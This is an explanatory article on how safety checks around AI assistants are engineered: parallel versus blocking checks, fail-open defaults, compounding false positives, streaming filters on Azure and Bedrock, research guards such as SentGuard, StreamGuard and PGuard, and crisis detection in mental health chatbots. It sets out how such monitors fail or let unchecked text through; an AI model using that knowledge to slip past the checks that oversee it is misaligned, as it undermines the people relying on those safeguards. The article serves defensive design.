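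OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Developers can also require human approval for a tool. The run then pauses before calling the tool, saves its state, and continues from the same point once someone approves or rejects the action, which can take minutes or days. OpenAI's example is a support agent that cancels a customer's order.

At the pharmacy, the customer is the obvious person to approve an order. Their approval would catch mistakes such as the wrong medicine or thirty boxes instead of three, but it wouldn't help a suicidal customer, who would approve their own order. A pharmacist could review orders instead, but reviewing every order would be slow and would remove much of the reason for having an assistant.

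It would be better to let the agent start immediately and make only the ordering tool wait. A developer could write a tool guardrail that holds each order until the crisis check returns a result. Customers who ask about opening hours would then get their answers without delay, and those who place an order might wait an extra 100 ms, which hardly anyone would notice. The same arrangement would suit any service where most conversations need only a text reply and a few lead to an action.

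### When the check itself breaks

All of this assumes that the check runs. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, whose ready-made checks developers can attach to the Agents SDK, fails open by default, meaning that it lets a message through if a check breaks. OpenAI's documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of what might break one. This could happen if a developer misspelled the checking model's name or the provider retired the model. The check would then fail on every message, and the results would look the same as for harmless messages.

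A service with few real violations might run like this for a long time, because its developers expect long stretches without a flag. Developers who don't switch to the library's fail-secure mode could send a test message that should always trip the check, perhaps every hour, and raise an alarm if it gets through.

The Agents SDK has had a similar bug. Its 2026 release notes, listed by NewReleases, include a fix that makes the SDK log an error in an output check instead of silently ignoring it. For authorised cybersecurity work, where an agent might attack the wrong computer, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or is unavailable. An assistant that orders medicine seems closer to that case than to a chatbot about dogs.

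The library handles rule violations by tool calls less strictly than other violations. By default, it rejects the call but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting halts the run. The lenient default is easier to defend here than it is for broken checks, because both settings prevent the action.

The library checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call by comparing the tool's action with what the user wanted. Its other checks, such as those for personal data and jailbreaks, run only on the agent's input and output. In the pharmacy example, the user asked for three boxes, so the order matches the user's intent and should pass the prompt injection check. Only a crisis check would stop it, and the developer would have to add one.

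According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, when a tripwire fires, the error includes the check's name and the stage at which it ran. A service can therefore show helplines when a crisis check fires and a plain refusal when a jailbreak check does. If a developer suppresses the error, the library returns the reply together with every check's result, which is useful for shadow deployment.

### Several checks at once

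Most services need more than one check. For example, a service might have three input checks that take 80, 150 and 400 ms, and a model that produces its first token after 600 ms. These figures are invented but plausible.

| Arrangement | Calculation | First token after |
|---|---|---|
| Each check in turn, then the model | 80 + 150 + 400 + 600 | 1,230 ms |
| All checks together, then the model | 400 + 600 | 1,000 ms |
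| Checks and model all together | the longest of 80, 150, 400 and 600 | 600 ms |

Running the checks in parallel saves 230 ms and adds no risk from tools, because the model still waits for all the checks to finish. Starting the model without waiting saves another 400 ms, but it can let a tool run before the checks are done. A developer worried about side effects can therefore run the checks in parallel and still make the model wait for them.

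If the slowest check takes 900 ms, the second arrangement produces its first token after 1,500 ms. The third still produces it after 600 ms, and the service can either show 300 ms of text that has not passed every check or hold the text back until 900 ms. Holding it back, as in the 2023 guide, is usually better, since the user still sees the reply 600 ms sooner than with blocking checks.

The time saved by running checks in parallel depends on what the checks do. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, checks are called "rails". NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running them together when they mostly wait for answers from other services, such as a model on another server. Checks that keep the computer's own processor busy may run no faster in parallel, because they compete for it. NVIDIA says that running up to five guardrails in parallel adds about half a second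 of delay.

Parallel checks can also conflict if they change the message. Suppose one check replaces phone numbers with a blank and another removes a suspected prompt injection. In sequence, the second works on text the first has already cleaned. In parallel, both start from the original, and if the program keeps only the version that arrives last, either the phone number or the injection remains. The result may differ from one run to the next, which makes the fault hard to find. NVIDIA tells developers to run such checks in sequence. A service could run the checks that rewrite text first, then run the rest in parallel on the result.

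Traefik's component for parallel checks cancels the remaining ones as soon as one blocks the message or returns an error. This saves money, but it can make a large difference to the user unless every check leads to the same refusal. For example, the pharmacy might run an 80 ms topic check and a 400 ms crisis check when a customer writes, "I can't go on like this, and my landlord is throwing me out on Friday." The topic check blocks the message because it isn't about medicine, and the component cancels the crisis check 320 ms before it would have finished, so the customer is told that the assistant can only help with orders.

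The developer could prevent this by always letting the crisis check finish and giving its response priority. A simpler option is to have the topic check only write its findings to the service's logs, as in Traefik's own example, where a safety classifier does the blocking.

Errors add up in the same way. Traefik's component fails closed, meaning that it rejects a message when a check breaks. If each of three checks breaks independently on one message in a thousand, the service rejects about three in a thousand harmless messages. Few operators would mind that, but with ten unreliable checks the rate would begin to matter, and developers might be tempted to let messages through when a check breaks.

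False positives add up too, as they could if GOV.UK Chat used separate checks. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, a harmless message has a 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, chance of passing all three, so about 3% are wrongly flagged. In a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day, nearly 3,000 would get a refusal or an unneeded helpline, compared with 1,000 for a single check.

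Real checks aren't independent, because the same words tend to mislead several of them. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested classifiers on 238 harmless questions, mostly about Chinese law and compliance, that contained alarming terms. One asked whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms would be a crime under a particular article of the criminal code. A model with no training on such questions flagged 85 of them, and another of a different design flagged 215, so at least 62 questions misled both. Some overlap would occur by chance at those error rates, but Chen links both models' mistakes to the same cause, that they react to the keywords and miss that the user is only asking. A parent who asks a health assistant how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler might well set off several checks for the same reason.

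Three checks that each have a 1% false-positive rate could therefore flag anything from 1% of harmless messages, if they all make the same mistakes, to 3%, if they never do. The lower figure is often a bad sign, because checks that wrongly flag the same harmless messages probably also miss the same dangerous ones. If three checks each catch 90% of emergencies, together they miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten, no better than a single check, if they all miss the same ones. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of check, and OpenAI's 2023 guide suggests adding fixed rules or traditional machine learning to a check that relies on a language model.

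### If the check is fast enough to wait for

The case for running checks in parallel depends on the checks being slow. If a check took 20 ms, a service could wait for it and would not have to discard replies or risk running tools too early. Chen's COGNIT-Guard is an attempt to build such a check. Llama Guard and similar classifiers generate their verdicts as text, which by Chen's estimate takes 200 to 600 ms. COGNIT-Guard processes the message once and outputs the probability that the message breaks the rules. It has 322 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of most chat models, and takes 21.77 ms on average on a Huawei AI chip.

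That figure leaves out the time needed to get the message to the chip, which was another 29 ms in Chen's live test. Partly for this reason, the complete system is a cascade. A simpler classifier on an ordinary processor examines every message first and passes it to the larger model only when its confidence is below 70%. In the live test, the first classifier handled 123 of 130 messages by itself in 39 ms on average, while the other seven took 89 ms. The overall average was 41.63 ms.

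With the 600 ms model from the earlier example, a blocking check of this speed would delay the first token to about 642 ms, a difference nobody would notice. A developer would have little reason to accept the complications of a parallel check, and the blocking check would be the obvious choice for an assistant with tools. It would also save money on blocked messages, since the main model would never start.

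The cost of the wasted work is rarely decisive, though. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes an experimental option in NeMo Guardrails that starts the main model at the same time as the input checks. In its example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so only the work on those is wasted. A service under attack from spammers could have a much higher share of unsafe requests and waste far more of the main model's time. The option doesn't support streaming, so for streamed requests the checks still run first.

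The stronger objection to fast blocking checks is that they may work well only on the kinds of questions they were trained for. On such questions, COGNIT-Guard caught 98.4% of violations and wrongly flagged only 0.42% of the harmless questions (one of 238). Chen also tested it on 2,100 questions from a broader Chinese safety benchmark, after adding some general examples to its training to improve its performance there. Its accuracy was 65%, and it wrongly flagged almost 20% of the harmless questions.

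A check that passed every question would have scored slightly higher than COGNIT-Guard, because about 67% of the benchmark's questions were harmless. Chen's figures also imply that COGNIT-Guard caught only about a third of the unsafe questions (239 of 694). GPT-4, now an old model, has a published score of 89% on the same benchmark, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because Chen converted the questions from multiple choice. Chen puts GPT-4's delay at more than 400 ms.

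The live test produced no false alarms on its 48 harmless messages, but with so few messages the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6%. Chen timed the messages without a queue, so a busy service would be slower.

Fast blocking checks therefore suit narrow, stable rules for which a developer can collect plenty of examples. They include pattern matching for personal data and perhaps a small classifier for a single kind of abuse. Checks that depend on context are harder to do with a small model. The pharmacy's crisis check may have to read the whole conversation, and perhaps earlier ones, to tell the customer who is going on holiday from the one who is suicidal. That would probably take a larger model and several hundred milliseconds.

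A service can use both kinds of check. The pharmacy could put its fast checks in the "preflight" stage of OpenAI's Guardrails library and its crisis check in the "input" stage, which runs beside the model, as long as the ordering tool waits for the crisis check to finish.

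## Checking an answer while it streams: Azure, Bedrock and sentence-level guards

GOV.UK Chat has not streamed its answers so far, so its output check can reject an answer before anyone reads it. Many consumer chatbots do stream, and a check on their finished replies comes too late to stop users from seeing a bad answer.

A service can instead check the reply in pieces. It must then either hold each piece back until it passes, or show it immediately and withdraw it if it fails. Microsoft and Amazon offer both options to companies that run chatbots on their clouds, and researchers have been trying to reduce the drawbacks of the choice.

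### Forty tokens or 1.2 seconds

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the service shows the text immediately. If the check flags a bad passage 0.8 seconds late, the user can see 50 × 0.8 = 40 tokens that it should have stopped. That is about 30 words, enough to tell someone with chest pain to take an antacid and wait until Monday.

If the service instead collects 50 tokens and checks them in 0.2 seconds, the first text appears 1.2 seconds after the model starts writing. The model keeps writing during the check, so the next 50 tokens are ready a second later and the delay doesn't build up.

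| Arrangement | First text after | Last text after | Checks per reply | Unchecked tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply, then show it | 8.2 s | 8.2 s | 1 | 0 |
| Hold back 50 tokens at a time | 1.2 s | 8.2 s | 8 | 0 |
| Hold back 10 tokens at a time | 0.4 s | 8.2 s | 40 | 0 |
| Show text at once, verdict 0.8 s late | almost at once | 8.0 s | varies | up to 40 |

The ten-token buffer looks like the best of these, but it needs five times as many checks as the 50-token one, and each check is based on less new text.

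Most people read about four words a second, so in 0.8 seconds a user reads only three or four of the 30 words displayed. If the app deletes the passage as soon as the verdict arrives, many users will have read very little of it, but if the app only stops the stream, all 30 words stay on the screen for the user to read. How the app handles a late verdict may therefore matter more than a few tenths of a second in the check.

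### How Azure and Bedrock stream

By default, the filter for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, holds text in a buffer and checks it one chunk at a time. It releases each chunk that passes, so users see the reply arrive in chunks, and returns an error if one fails. In the other mode, which Microsoft calls the Asynchronous Filter, each token goes out immediately and the filter checks it afterwards.

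Microsoft guarantees that a late verdict will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. At about four characters per English token, that is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds at the speed in the example. The 0.8 seconds above is much shorter, but 1,000 characters is a limit and many verdicts may come sooner.

A recorded stream in Microsoft's documentation comes very close to the limit. The user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the model starts to write them out. The filter for copyrighted text then stops the stream and flags characters 65 to 1,056. Azure had already sent all of them, so a user would have had almost 1,000 characters of flagged text on the screen.

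When Microsoft announced the asynchronous mode in 2023, only customers with special approval could use it. The company has since opened it to all customers, so a developer might now switch modes as an ordinary setting, without thinking much about safety.

AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit that developers use to build AI apps, covers complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. It passes on a fix from users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. This fixes the choppy display by releasing text before the check has finished. The toolkit also has a function that smooths the display without changing the filter, which seems a much better answer to a mostly cosmetic problem.

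Microsoft estimates that guardrails add 50 to 100 ms at each point where they run, such as the user's input or the model's output. Filling the buffer adds to that delay, and at 50 tokens a second it may well take longer than the check. Even the default mode doesn't guarantee that every reply gets checked, because if the filter fails, replies go through unchecked, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

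Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to host models for other companies, offers the same two options, called "synchronous" and "asynchronous". Synchronous mode is the default and scans each chunk before releasing it. Asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones after it finds a violation. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes synchronous mode as more accurate because it scans chunks before releasing them, which doesn't necessarily mean that it judges any particular chunk better.

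Bedrock also can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces details such as phone numbers with a blank, which has to happen before the text reaches the user. A service that relies on masking must therefore use synchronous mode, even if that slows the display.

### How much text to check at a time

Bedrock runs an agent's guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. That is about twelve tokens, or a quarter of a second of writing in the example. Developers can set a longer interval to run fewer checks on larger chunks.

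AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a scenario in which 15 developers start using a coding assistant at the same time, and each asks for a function of about 5,000 characters. Checking every 50 characters takes 100 checks per function, or 1,500 in total, and Bedrock starts rejecting requests. AWS recommends checking code every 1,000 characters instead, which cuts the number of checks by a factor of 20. It also suggests skipping the checks during writing and scanning the finished code just before the assistant saves it.

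AWS considers continuous checking fine for chat because it puts chatbot replies at 100 to 500 characters, which means two to ten checks at 50 characters each. But the 400-token reply in the example has about 1,600 characters and would need 32 checks. AWS measures guardrail use in "text units" of up to 1,000 characters, counting a partly filled unit as a full one and each type of safeguard separately. With three types, the 32 small checks would use 96 units, while two checks at the longer interval would use six.

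The setting for code would make a chatbot's users wait too long, though. At 50 tokens a second, a model needs about five seconds to write 1,000 characters, and in synchronous mode the user would see nothing until then. An interval of 200 characters would be a reasonable compromise for this reply. The first text would appear after about a second, and the guardrail would run eight checks instead of 32.

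Kong, a company whose software sits between applications and models, offers a similar setting for services that use Amazon's guardrails. The example in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* uses a buffer of 50 tokens, the same as in the table above. Kong's software checks only the user's input by default, so setting a buffer size does not protect the replies unless the developer also switches on output checks.

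### Which mode the companies recommend

Microsoft's *Content streaming* gives the most specific advice. It recommends the default mode for apps that put safety and compliance first or can't remove text they have already shown, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous filter for apps where speed is critical, shown text can be removed and other safety controls are in place, such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants. A health assistant belongs in the first group.

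AWS leaves the choice to developers and advises them to weigh speed against accurate moderation, which is sound advice but not much help to those who need both.

OpenAI's Guardrails library has only two settings. By default it doesn't stream, and all checks finish before the user sees any output. If the developer turns streaming on, the preflight and input checks run first, then the reply streams to the user while the output checks run in parallel. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content may appear briefly in this mode. OpenAI recommends the default for work where compliance is critical, and streaming for low-risk applications where delay matters. Neither setting releases the reply in checked chunks, so a developer who wants that has to build it or use a cloud provider's filter.

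None of this advice includes figures for how often the faster modes show users something harmful. The rate would depend heavily on the main model. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, showing it for five seconds may be tolerable in a writing assistant. The same setting would be much riskier with a model that users can easily manipulate.

A service can choose the streaming mode separately for each request. On Bedrock, the mode is a request parameter. On Azure, an app can name a guardrail configuration for each request, and that configuration includes the streaming mode. A health assistant could therefore show text immediately when someone asks how to descale a kettle, and switch to checked chunks when an input check finds symptoms. Most users would notice no delay, and only those whom a bad answer could harm most would have to wait a second.

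### What to do with a late verdict

On Azure, if the filter flags a reply after some of it has been shown, it ends the stream and the app receives a signal. The app has to check for that signal, or it may handle a filtered reply as if it had finished early. Microsoft strongly recommends that the app then remove the text or show the user other safety information. In the same situation, Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow, and the app has to deal with those already on the screen.

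Deleting the text from the screen isn't always enough. Many apps save the conversation and send it back to the model with the next message, so the text could influence later replies unless the app also deletes it from the saved conversation. The app may also have copied the text into a notification or an email, or read it aloud.

Azure reports how far its filter has got in the text, so an app could receive tokens immediately but display only those the filter has already passed. This would recreate the default mode inside the app, but the developer could choose what to hold back. A health assistant might show general explanations at once and wait for the filter before showing any text that mentions a dose.

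In a well-known case of withdrawn text, the Guardian reported in January 2025 that a user in Mexico had asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app displayed the model's reasoning, which mentioned the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong, and then started an answer critical of the Chinese state. It suddenly replaced the text with a message that it wasn't sure how to approach this type of question, and suggested talking about maths, coding or logic instead.

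This was political censorship rather than protection of the user, but a late safety verdict would look much the same to the user. The user had read enough to describe the answer to a newspaper, and the disappearance drew more attention to the answer than it would have received by itself. A bland replacement message would be even worse in a medical app. Someone who sees "take an antacid" replaced by an offer to discuss something else may well take the antacid. The replacement should say that the earlier advice was wrong and tell the user to call an ambulance.

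Late verdicts also cause smaller problems for the company. Microsoft charges for the tokens the model wrote before the filter stopped it. Microsoft also offers customers some legal protection against copyright claims over a model's output, but this may not cover text that the filter flags only after release.

### SentGuard: one sentence behind

Azure and Bedrock fill their buffers by length, so a chunk can end mid-sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reply at punctuation marks instead. A buffer holds the first sentence, and while the main model writes the second, a separate guard model reads the user's question and the first sentence. If the guard passes that sentence, the app displays it, and the guard then checks the question and the first two sentences together. The display stays about one sentence behind the model.

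This would help with the kind of answer that worried GOV.UK Chat's designers, where "You should apply before your baby is born" sounds like personal advice until the rest of the sentence turns it into a general rule. But some chunks may not be full sentences. Yu and colleagues' replies averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, or about ten tokens per chunk, which is short for a sentence.

A guard that checks partial replies needs to be trained on them. Yu and colleagues built a dataset called StreamSafe, with 62,000 full and partial conversations in eight categories of harm. Some came from an existing public collection. For the others, they generated potentially harmful questions and collected both safe and unsafe replies. They then cut the replies off at various points, with more cuts around the sentence where an unsafe reply first turns unsafe. They trained the guard, a language model with about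 four billion parameters, first on full conversations and then on a mixture of full and partial ones.

Training on partial replies made a large difference. On WildGuardTest, an outside benchmark, a version of SentGuard trained only on full conversations caught 61% of unsafe replies within two sentences, compared with 89% for the final version. Guards trained on finished replies can also raise far too many false alarms when they check partial ones. On StreamSafe's test set, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of the safe replies at some point during the stream. SentGuard has an advantage on that test because its training data came from the same dataset, but a developer who runs an off-the-shelf classifier on every chunk could easily run into this problem.

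Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and about 97% within six. On the BeaverTails benchmark, it flagged 76% of unsafe replies at the first sentence and 84% by the second. These figures count from the start of the reply, not from the point where the harm begins, so they don't directly measure how much harmful text a user would see. If a reply is harmful from its first sentence and the guard flags it only at the second, the app has already displayed the first. A buffer prevents users from seeing unchecked text, but it doesn't stop harmful text that the check wrongly passes.

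The delay is small. Each check took 36 ms on average. If the main model paused for every check, 16 checks would add 576 ms to a reply. Because the model keeps writing during the checks, only the last one adds time, so the total is 36 ms at speeds between 20 and 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes faster than the guard can check, and the added time rises to 102.5 ms. Yu and colleagues calculated these totals by replaying stored replies at different speeds, so they leave out network delays and queues on a busy server. The totals also measure only the delay at the end of the reply. The first text can't appear until a complete chunk has been written and checked, which at 50 tokens a second takes about 0.2 seconds plus 36 ms.

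SentGuard handles only text. Voice assistants need a buffer more than chatbots do, because an app can't take back a sentence the user has already heard. A buffer is also harder to build for speech, which has no punctuation to show where to split it.

### What 7.41% would mean in practice

SentGuard's average false-positive rate was 7.41%, so it wrongly flagged about one safe reply in 13 at some point before the end. This is low compared with some of the alternatives in the same tests, but very high for a consumer service. At that rate, a service that sends 100,000 harmless replies a day would cut off 7,410 of them. If the errors were independent, a user who received ten harmless replies would have a 54% chance of losing at least one.

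If 100 of the 100,000 replies were unsafe and SentGuard caught 97 of them, it would also flag about 7,400 safe replies, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because safety benchmarks contain many replies to provocative questions, while most people ask about everyday things such as recipes and spreadsheets. The benchmark rates ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. Even a tenth of the average rate would interrupt 741 harmless replies a day.

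False alarms add up over the chunks of a reply, much as they do over several separate checks. If a guard runs 16 independent checks per reply, each with a false-positive rate of just under 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm is 7.41% per reply, and about 21% for a reply three times as long. The increase would be smaller if the errors overlap, but a developer who tests a guard on single chunks and sees 0.5% could greatly underestimate the rate for whole replies.

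It would be sensible not to end the reply because of a single flag. SentGuard can label text "uncertain" as well as safe or unsafe, which allows the service to keep checking. The service could also pause the display and recheck the text with a slower, more accurate model. If that took a second, about 7% of harmless replies would pause for a second partway through, which few users would mind as much as losing the answer.

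### Forecasting harm before it appears

SentGuard learned to recognise text that has already become unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a guard trained to estimate how likely the rest of a reply is to be harmful. In the paper's example, a reply begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard that looks for harmful content may pass those words because nothing in them is dangerous yet, but most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful.

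To create the training data, they took partial replies and had four language models each write four different continuations. Another safety classifier then scored each completed reply between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). The target for the partial reply is the average of the scores:

risk = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) / 16

If 12 of the 16 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. A reply that has only reached "The first" would have a low target, even if the original reply turned out unsafe, because most continuations of those words are harmless. Nobody therefore has to mark the exact word at which a reply becomes unsafe, which is slow and often subjective. The questions and replies came from the training portions of four public safety datasets.

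Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. The largest version intervened by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5% and never in 4.9% (about 40 replies). Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size that detects harm already present, missed 7.9% (about 64 replies). On harmless replies that contain alarming words, StreamGuard's false-positive rate was 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 4.6%.

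The test provides little evidence about replies that start well and go wrong later, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the examples. An intervention also counts as on time if it comes at the last word of the harmful sentence, when a service without a buffer would already have shown nearly all of it. Forecasting allows earlier intervention, but it would still work better with a short buffer.

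StreamGuard makes a decision at every token, so at 50 tokens a second it falls behind if each decision takes more than 20 ms. Kavumba and colleagues therefore compare its decision time with the time the main model needs per token. A smaller guard would leave more time to spare, and the results for one are encouraging. A version with one billion parameters, an eighth of the size of the largest, was on time in 92.9% of cases and missed 5.5%, although its false-positive rate rose to 6.3%.

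The forecasts depend on the general chat models that wrote the continuations, and a particular service's model may finish the same sentence very differently. A health assistant that writes "If you took all of those tablets at once, you would" might be about to explain why the user should call a poisons line. If the general models tended to continue less carefully, the guard would learn to flag this opening even though it is safe in the health assistant. Any mistakes by the classifier that scored the continuations would also end up in the training data.

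### Reading the main model's internal states

SentGuard and StreamGuard are separate models that have to read the reply from scratch. The main model has already processed that text, and its intermediate calculations contain a good deal of information about what the text means. *PGuard* (2026), by Alibaba's AAIG team, describes a guard that uses these calculations directly. Anthropic has done something similar in its own classifiers.

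At each token, PGuard combines the main model's internal states from several layers and passes the result to a small classifier, which outputs a risk score for each category. Only the added parts need training, and the main model stays unchanged. The simplest version judges each token's states separately. Others keep a running memory of the reply, which helps when the danger builds up over several sentences, and they detected harmful replies better in Alibaba's tests. The team trained PGuard on examples from 29 risk categories, with labels on segments of text rather than on every token.

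PGuard's score comes from the same calculation that produces the next token, so it hardly lags behind the text. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time, which is 0.07 to 0.18 seconds spread over an eight-second reply. A service could probably show text immediately and still stop within a token or two of PGuard's first alarm. The words that led up to the alarm would already be on the screen, though, so a buffer of a few tokens would still be worthwhile.

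PGuard's accuracy is less certain. On users' text questions, it had an average F1 of 0.836. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and a check with 84% precision and 84% recall would score about the same. Alibaba describes this as approaching the performance of a dedicated guard model. But the score doesn't cover replies as they stream, and it comes from a version attached to a nine-billion-parameter model, while the running times come from the much larger model. These results therefore don't show that a single installation would be both that accurate and that fast.

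PGuard's bigger limitation is that it reads the main model's internal states, which only whoever runs the model can do. A small company that rents a model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's service therefore can't install it. The company could use PGuard with an open-weight model on its own servers, but would have to train the added parts for that model and probably retrain them whenever it switched to another. SentGuard and StreamGuard need only the text, so they can work with almost any model.

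PGuard can also serve as the first stage of a cascade. It scores every token of every reply, and a slower, more expensive external model reviews only what it flags. This may be the most practical use for a guard with a modest F1. The first stage can be oversensitive if its flags only pause the text briefly, and the external model processes only a small fraction of the traffic.

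## Crisis checks in mental health apps: Grow Therapy, SonderMind and Ash

Streaming guards check the model's reply for harm. In a mental health app, the first sign of danger usually comes from the user, and the app has to detect it even if the reply would have been harmless. It also has to help someone who is thinking about suicide reach a person, not just stop the conversation.

Grow Therapy, SonderMind and Slingshot AI have described their crisis checks in some detail. The first two connect clients with therapists in the United States, and each offers a chatbot for the time between sessions. Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. All three companies run a separate check on users' messages, but they differ on whether users should wait for it and what should happen when it flags a message.

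### Grow Therapy: two model calls for every message

Grow's clients use its chatbot, coach, to practise skills from therapy, think through a difficult situation or collect topics for the next session. Nearly 80,000 clients used it in its first five months, according to *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026). Users must be adults with a current or recent therapy appointment, and their therapist can read the conversations by default.

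Smalley explains in *Building coach*, on Grow's engineering blog, that each message starts two language model calls at the same time. One model writes the reply, while the other, the safety guardrail, checks the client's message for signs of self-harm, harm to others or physical distress. This is the parallel pattern in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Grow also gives its models context such as earlier coach conversations and session summaries, which could help the guardrail tell a passing remark from a worsening pattern.

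The engineers considered putting a classifier ahead of both calls to sort messages by type, but decided against it for now because every extra model call adds a delay they can't fully control. That seems reasonable for crisis detection, since the guardrail already checks every message.

Smalley doesn't say whether the app holds back the reply until the guardrail check finishes. Suppose a client writes that their family would be better off without them, and the reply is ready after two seconds but the check takes three. If the app waits, the client sees only the crisis resources; otherwise, they read sympathetic text for a second before the chat stops. Seeing that text is much less dangerous than seeing bad medical advice, but the interruption could be jarring, especially in coach's voice mode, where the client would hear the voice break off.

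Coach can also create session topics and help with appointments through tool calls that the model's supplier makes from its own servers. If one of those tools can cancel an appointment, that call should wait for the guardrail check to finish, like the online pharmacy's orders.

### Four layers, three of them language models

Grow divides its protection into four layers. For moderate distress, such as a client struggling with gambling, Grow's coach offers suitable resources and asks structured follow-up questions. The conversation continues, and the company's clinicians review a selection of these cases.

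The guardrail handles more serious danger. When it fires, the app pauses the conversation and directs the client to emergency services or 988, the American suicide and crisis line. It also alerts the client's therapist.

An automatic system behind these layers scores every reply and keeps an overall score for the conversation. If it finds a safety concern that the other layers missed, it sends the conversation to Grow's clinicians. Nobody at Grow watches the chats in real time, so a client in crisis may have closed the app long before a clinician reads the conversation.

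As the last layer, the therapist can turn coach off. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* lists active psychosis and severe crisis among the reasons coach may not suit a client. A therapist who knows the client can act on things that never appear in the chat, but only after noticing a problem.

Only the therapist's judgment doesn't depend on a language model reading the client's words, so the other three layers could all miss the same indirect hint. Grow also uses the scoring system's LLM judge to test new prompts before release. In those tests, one model plays a client who grows more distressed, behaves aggressively or tries a jailbreak, and the judge scores the conversation in 20 ways. If the judge tends to overlook a certain kind of hint, it could pass a faulty prompt and would then miss the same fault in live conversations.

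### What the 99% figure measures

Smalley claims that the system correctly identifies 99% of potential safety concerns. In its April launch announcement, Grow Therapy (2026) says the figure comes from a quality review in which licensed clinicians regularly audit the safety flags and some random samples. The figure applies to "relevant conversations", but Grow doesn't define that phrase or say how many conversations were reviewed.

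The figure could greatly overstate the system's recall, depending on the mix of flagged and randomly sampled conversations behind it. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 1,000 with a real concern, and the system catches 700 of them. Clinicians review all the flags and a random 1,000 of the other conversations. They confirm the 700 correct flags, but their random sample contains only about three of the 300 missed cases. The system would then appear to have caught 700 of 703 concerns, or 99.6%, when its true recall is 70%.

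Grow may have corrected for this by giving the random sample more weight. But without the method or the numbers, the 99% figure is weak evidence about how many crises the system misses. The figure also seems to describe the layers together, so it doesn't measure how well the guardrail works by itself.

Neither source gives a false-positive rate. If 1% of conversations contain a real concern, a guardrail with 99% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would wrongly pause about two conversations for each one it pauses correctly. Grow could easily publish its false-positive rate, because its clinicians already review the flags. The engineers use shadow deployment for new versions of coach's main prompt and could do the same for the guardrail.

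An outside study may eventually provide better evidence. In June, Grow Therapy (2026) announced a partnership with Stanford University. Researchers and a panel of psychiatrists there will test how often leading models respond harmfully to mental health crises and whether adding a dedicated safety reviewer reduces the harm. The test cases will come from conversations that Grow's screening systems sent for human review. These should be more realistic than invented cases, but they will leave out any crisis the screening missed, and those crises may also be the hardest for another reviewer to catch.

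### What a wrong pause costs

Grow would rather occasionally frustrate a client with an unnecessary pause than miss someone who needs help. Most people would agree in principle, but the number of unnecessary pauses this justifies depends on what a pause does, and Grow's does much more than show a helpline.

When the guardrail fires, coach stays disabled until someone restores it. According to Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, an alert appears in the therapist's dashboard, and the therapist decides whether to turn coach back on. Grow's clinicians can also restore access if they find that the guardrail fired by mistake. Neither route has a published time limit. A client who makes a badly phrased joke on Friday could lose coach for the whole weekend if the therapist doesn't open the dashboard until Monday.

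The client may lose some privacy as well. Coach has a private mode that hides messages from the therapist, except those the system identifies as a potential safety concern. The exception is easy to defend when the concern is real, since the therapist may be the best person to help, but a false alarm could reveal something the client wasn't ready to discuss. Clients might also learn that certain words shut down the chat and alert their therapist, and avoid those words when they most need to use them.

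In *Use coach in the iOS mobile app*, Grow Therapy warns clients in advance that coach isn't a crisis tool, and that it will pause and their therapist will be alerted if a concern is detected. The warning makes the pause less surprising, but it doesn't shorten the pause when the detection is mistaken.

When the guardrail's result is doubtful, a pause of a few minutes, or a banner beside a chat that continues, would disrupt the user less than a full pause. Grow already has something like this for moderate distress. The full pause makes more sense when the result is fairly certain, or when continuing the chat would be dangerous.

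### Sonder: waiting for the check

SonderMind accepts the delay that Grow wanted to avoid. Its chatbot, Sonder, has an input check that examines each message before the main model responds, and an output check that examines the reply and the whole conversation. Each uses separate LLM judges. In their conference talk *Evals Driven-Development*, Reed, Revere and Keller (2026) argue that this separation makes the checks harder to manipulate and easier to test, and that the subject is sensitive enough to justify the extra time and cost. They give no figures for the delay.

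If a user asks an innocent question about sleep and the reply recommends a particular medicine, Sonder's output check is supposed to catch it. Grow would rely on the main model's instructions and the later scoring instead.

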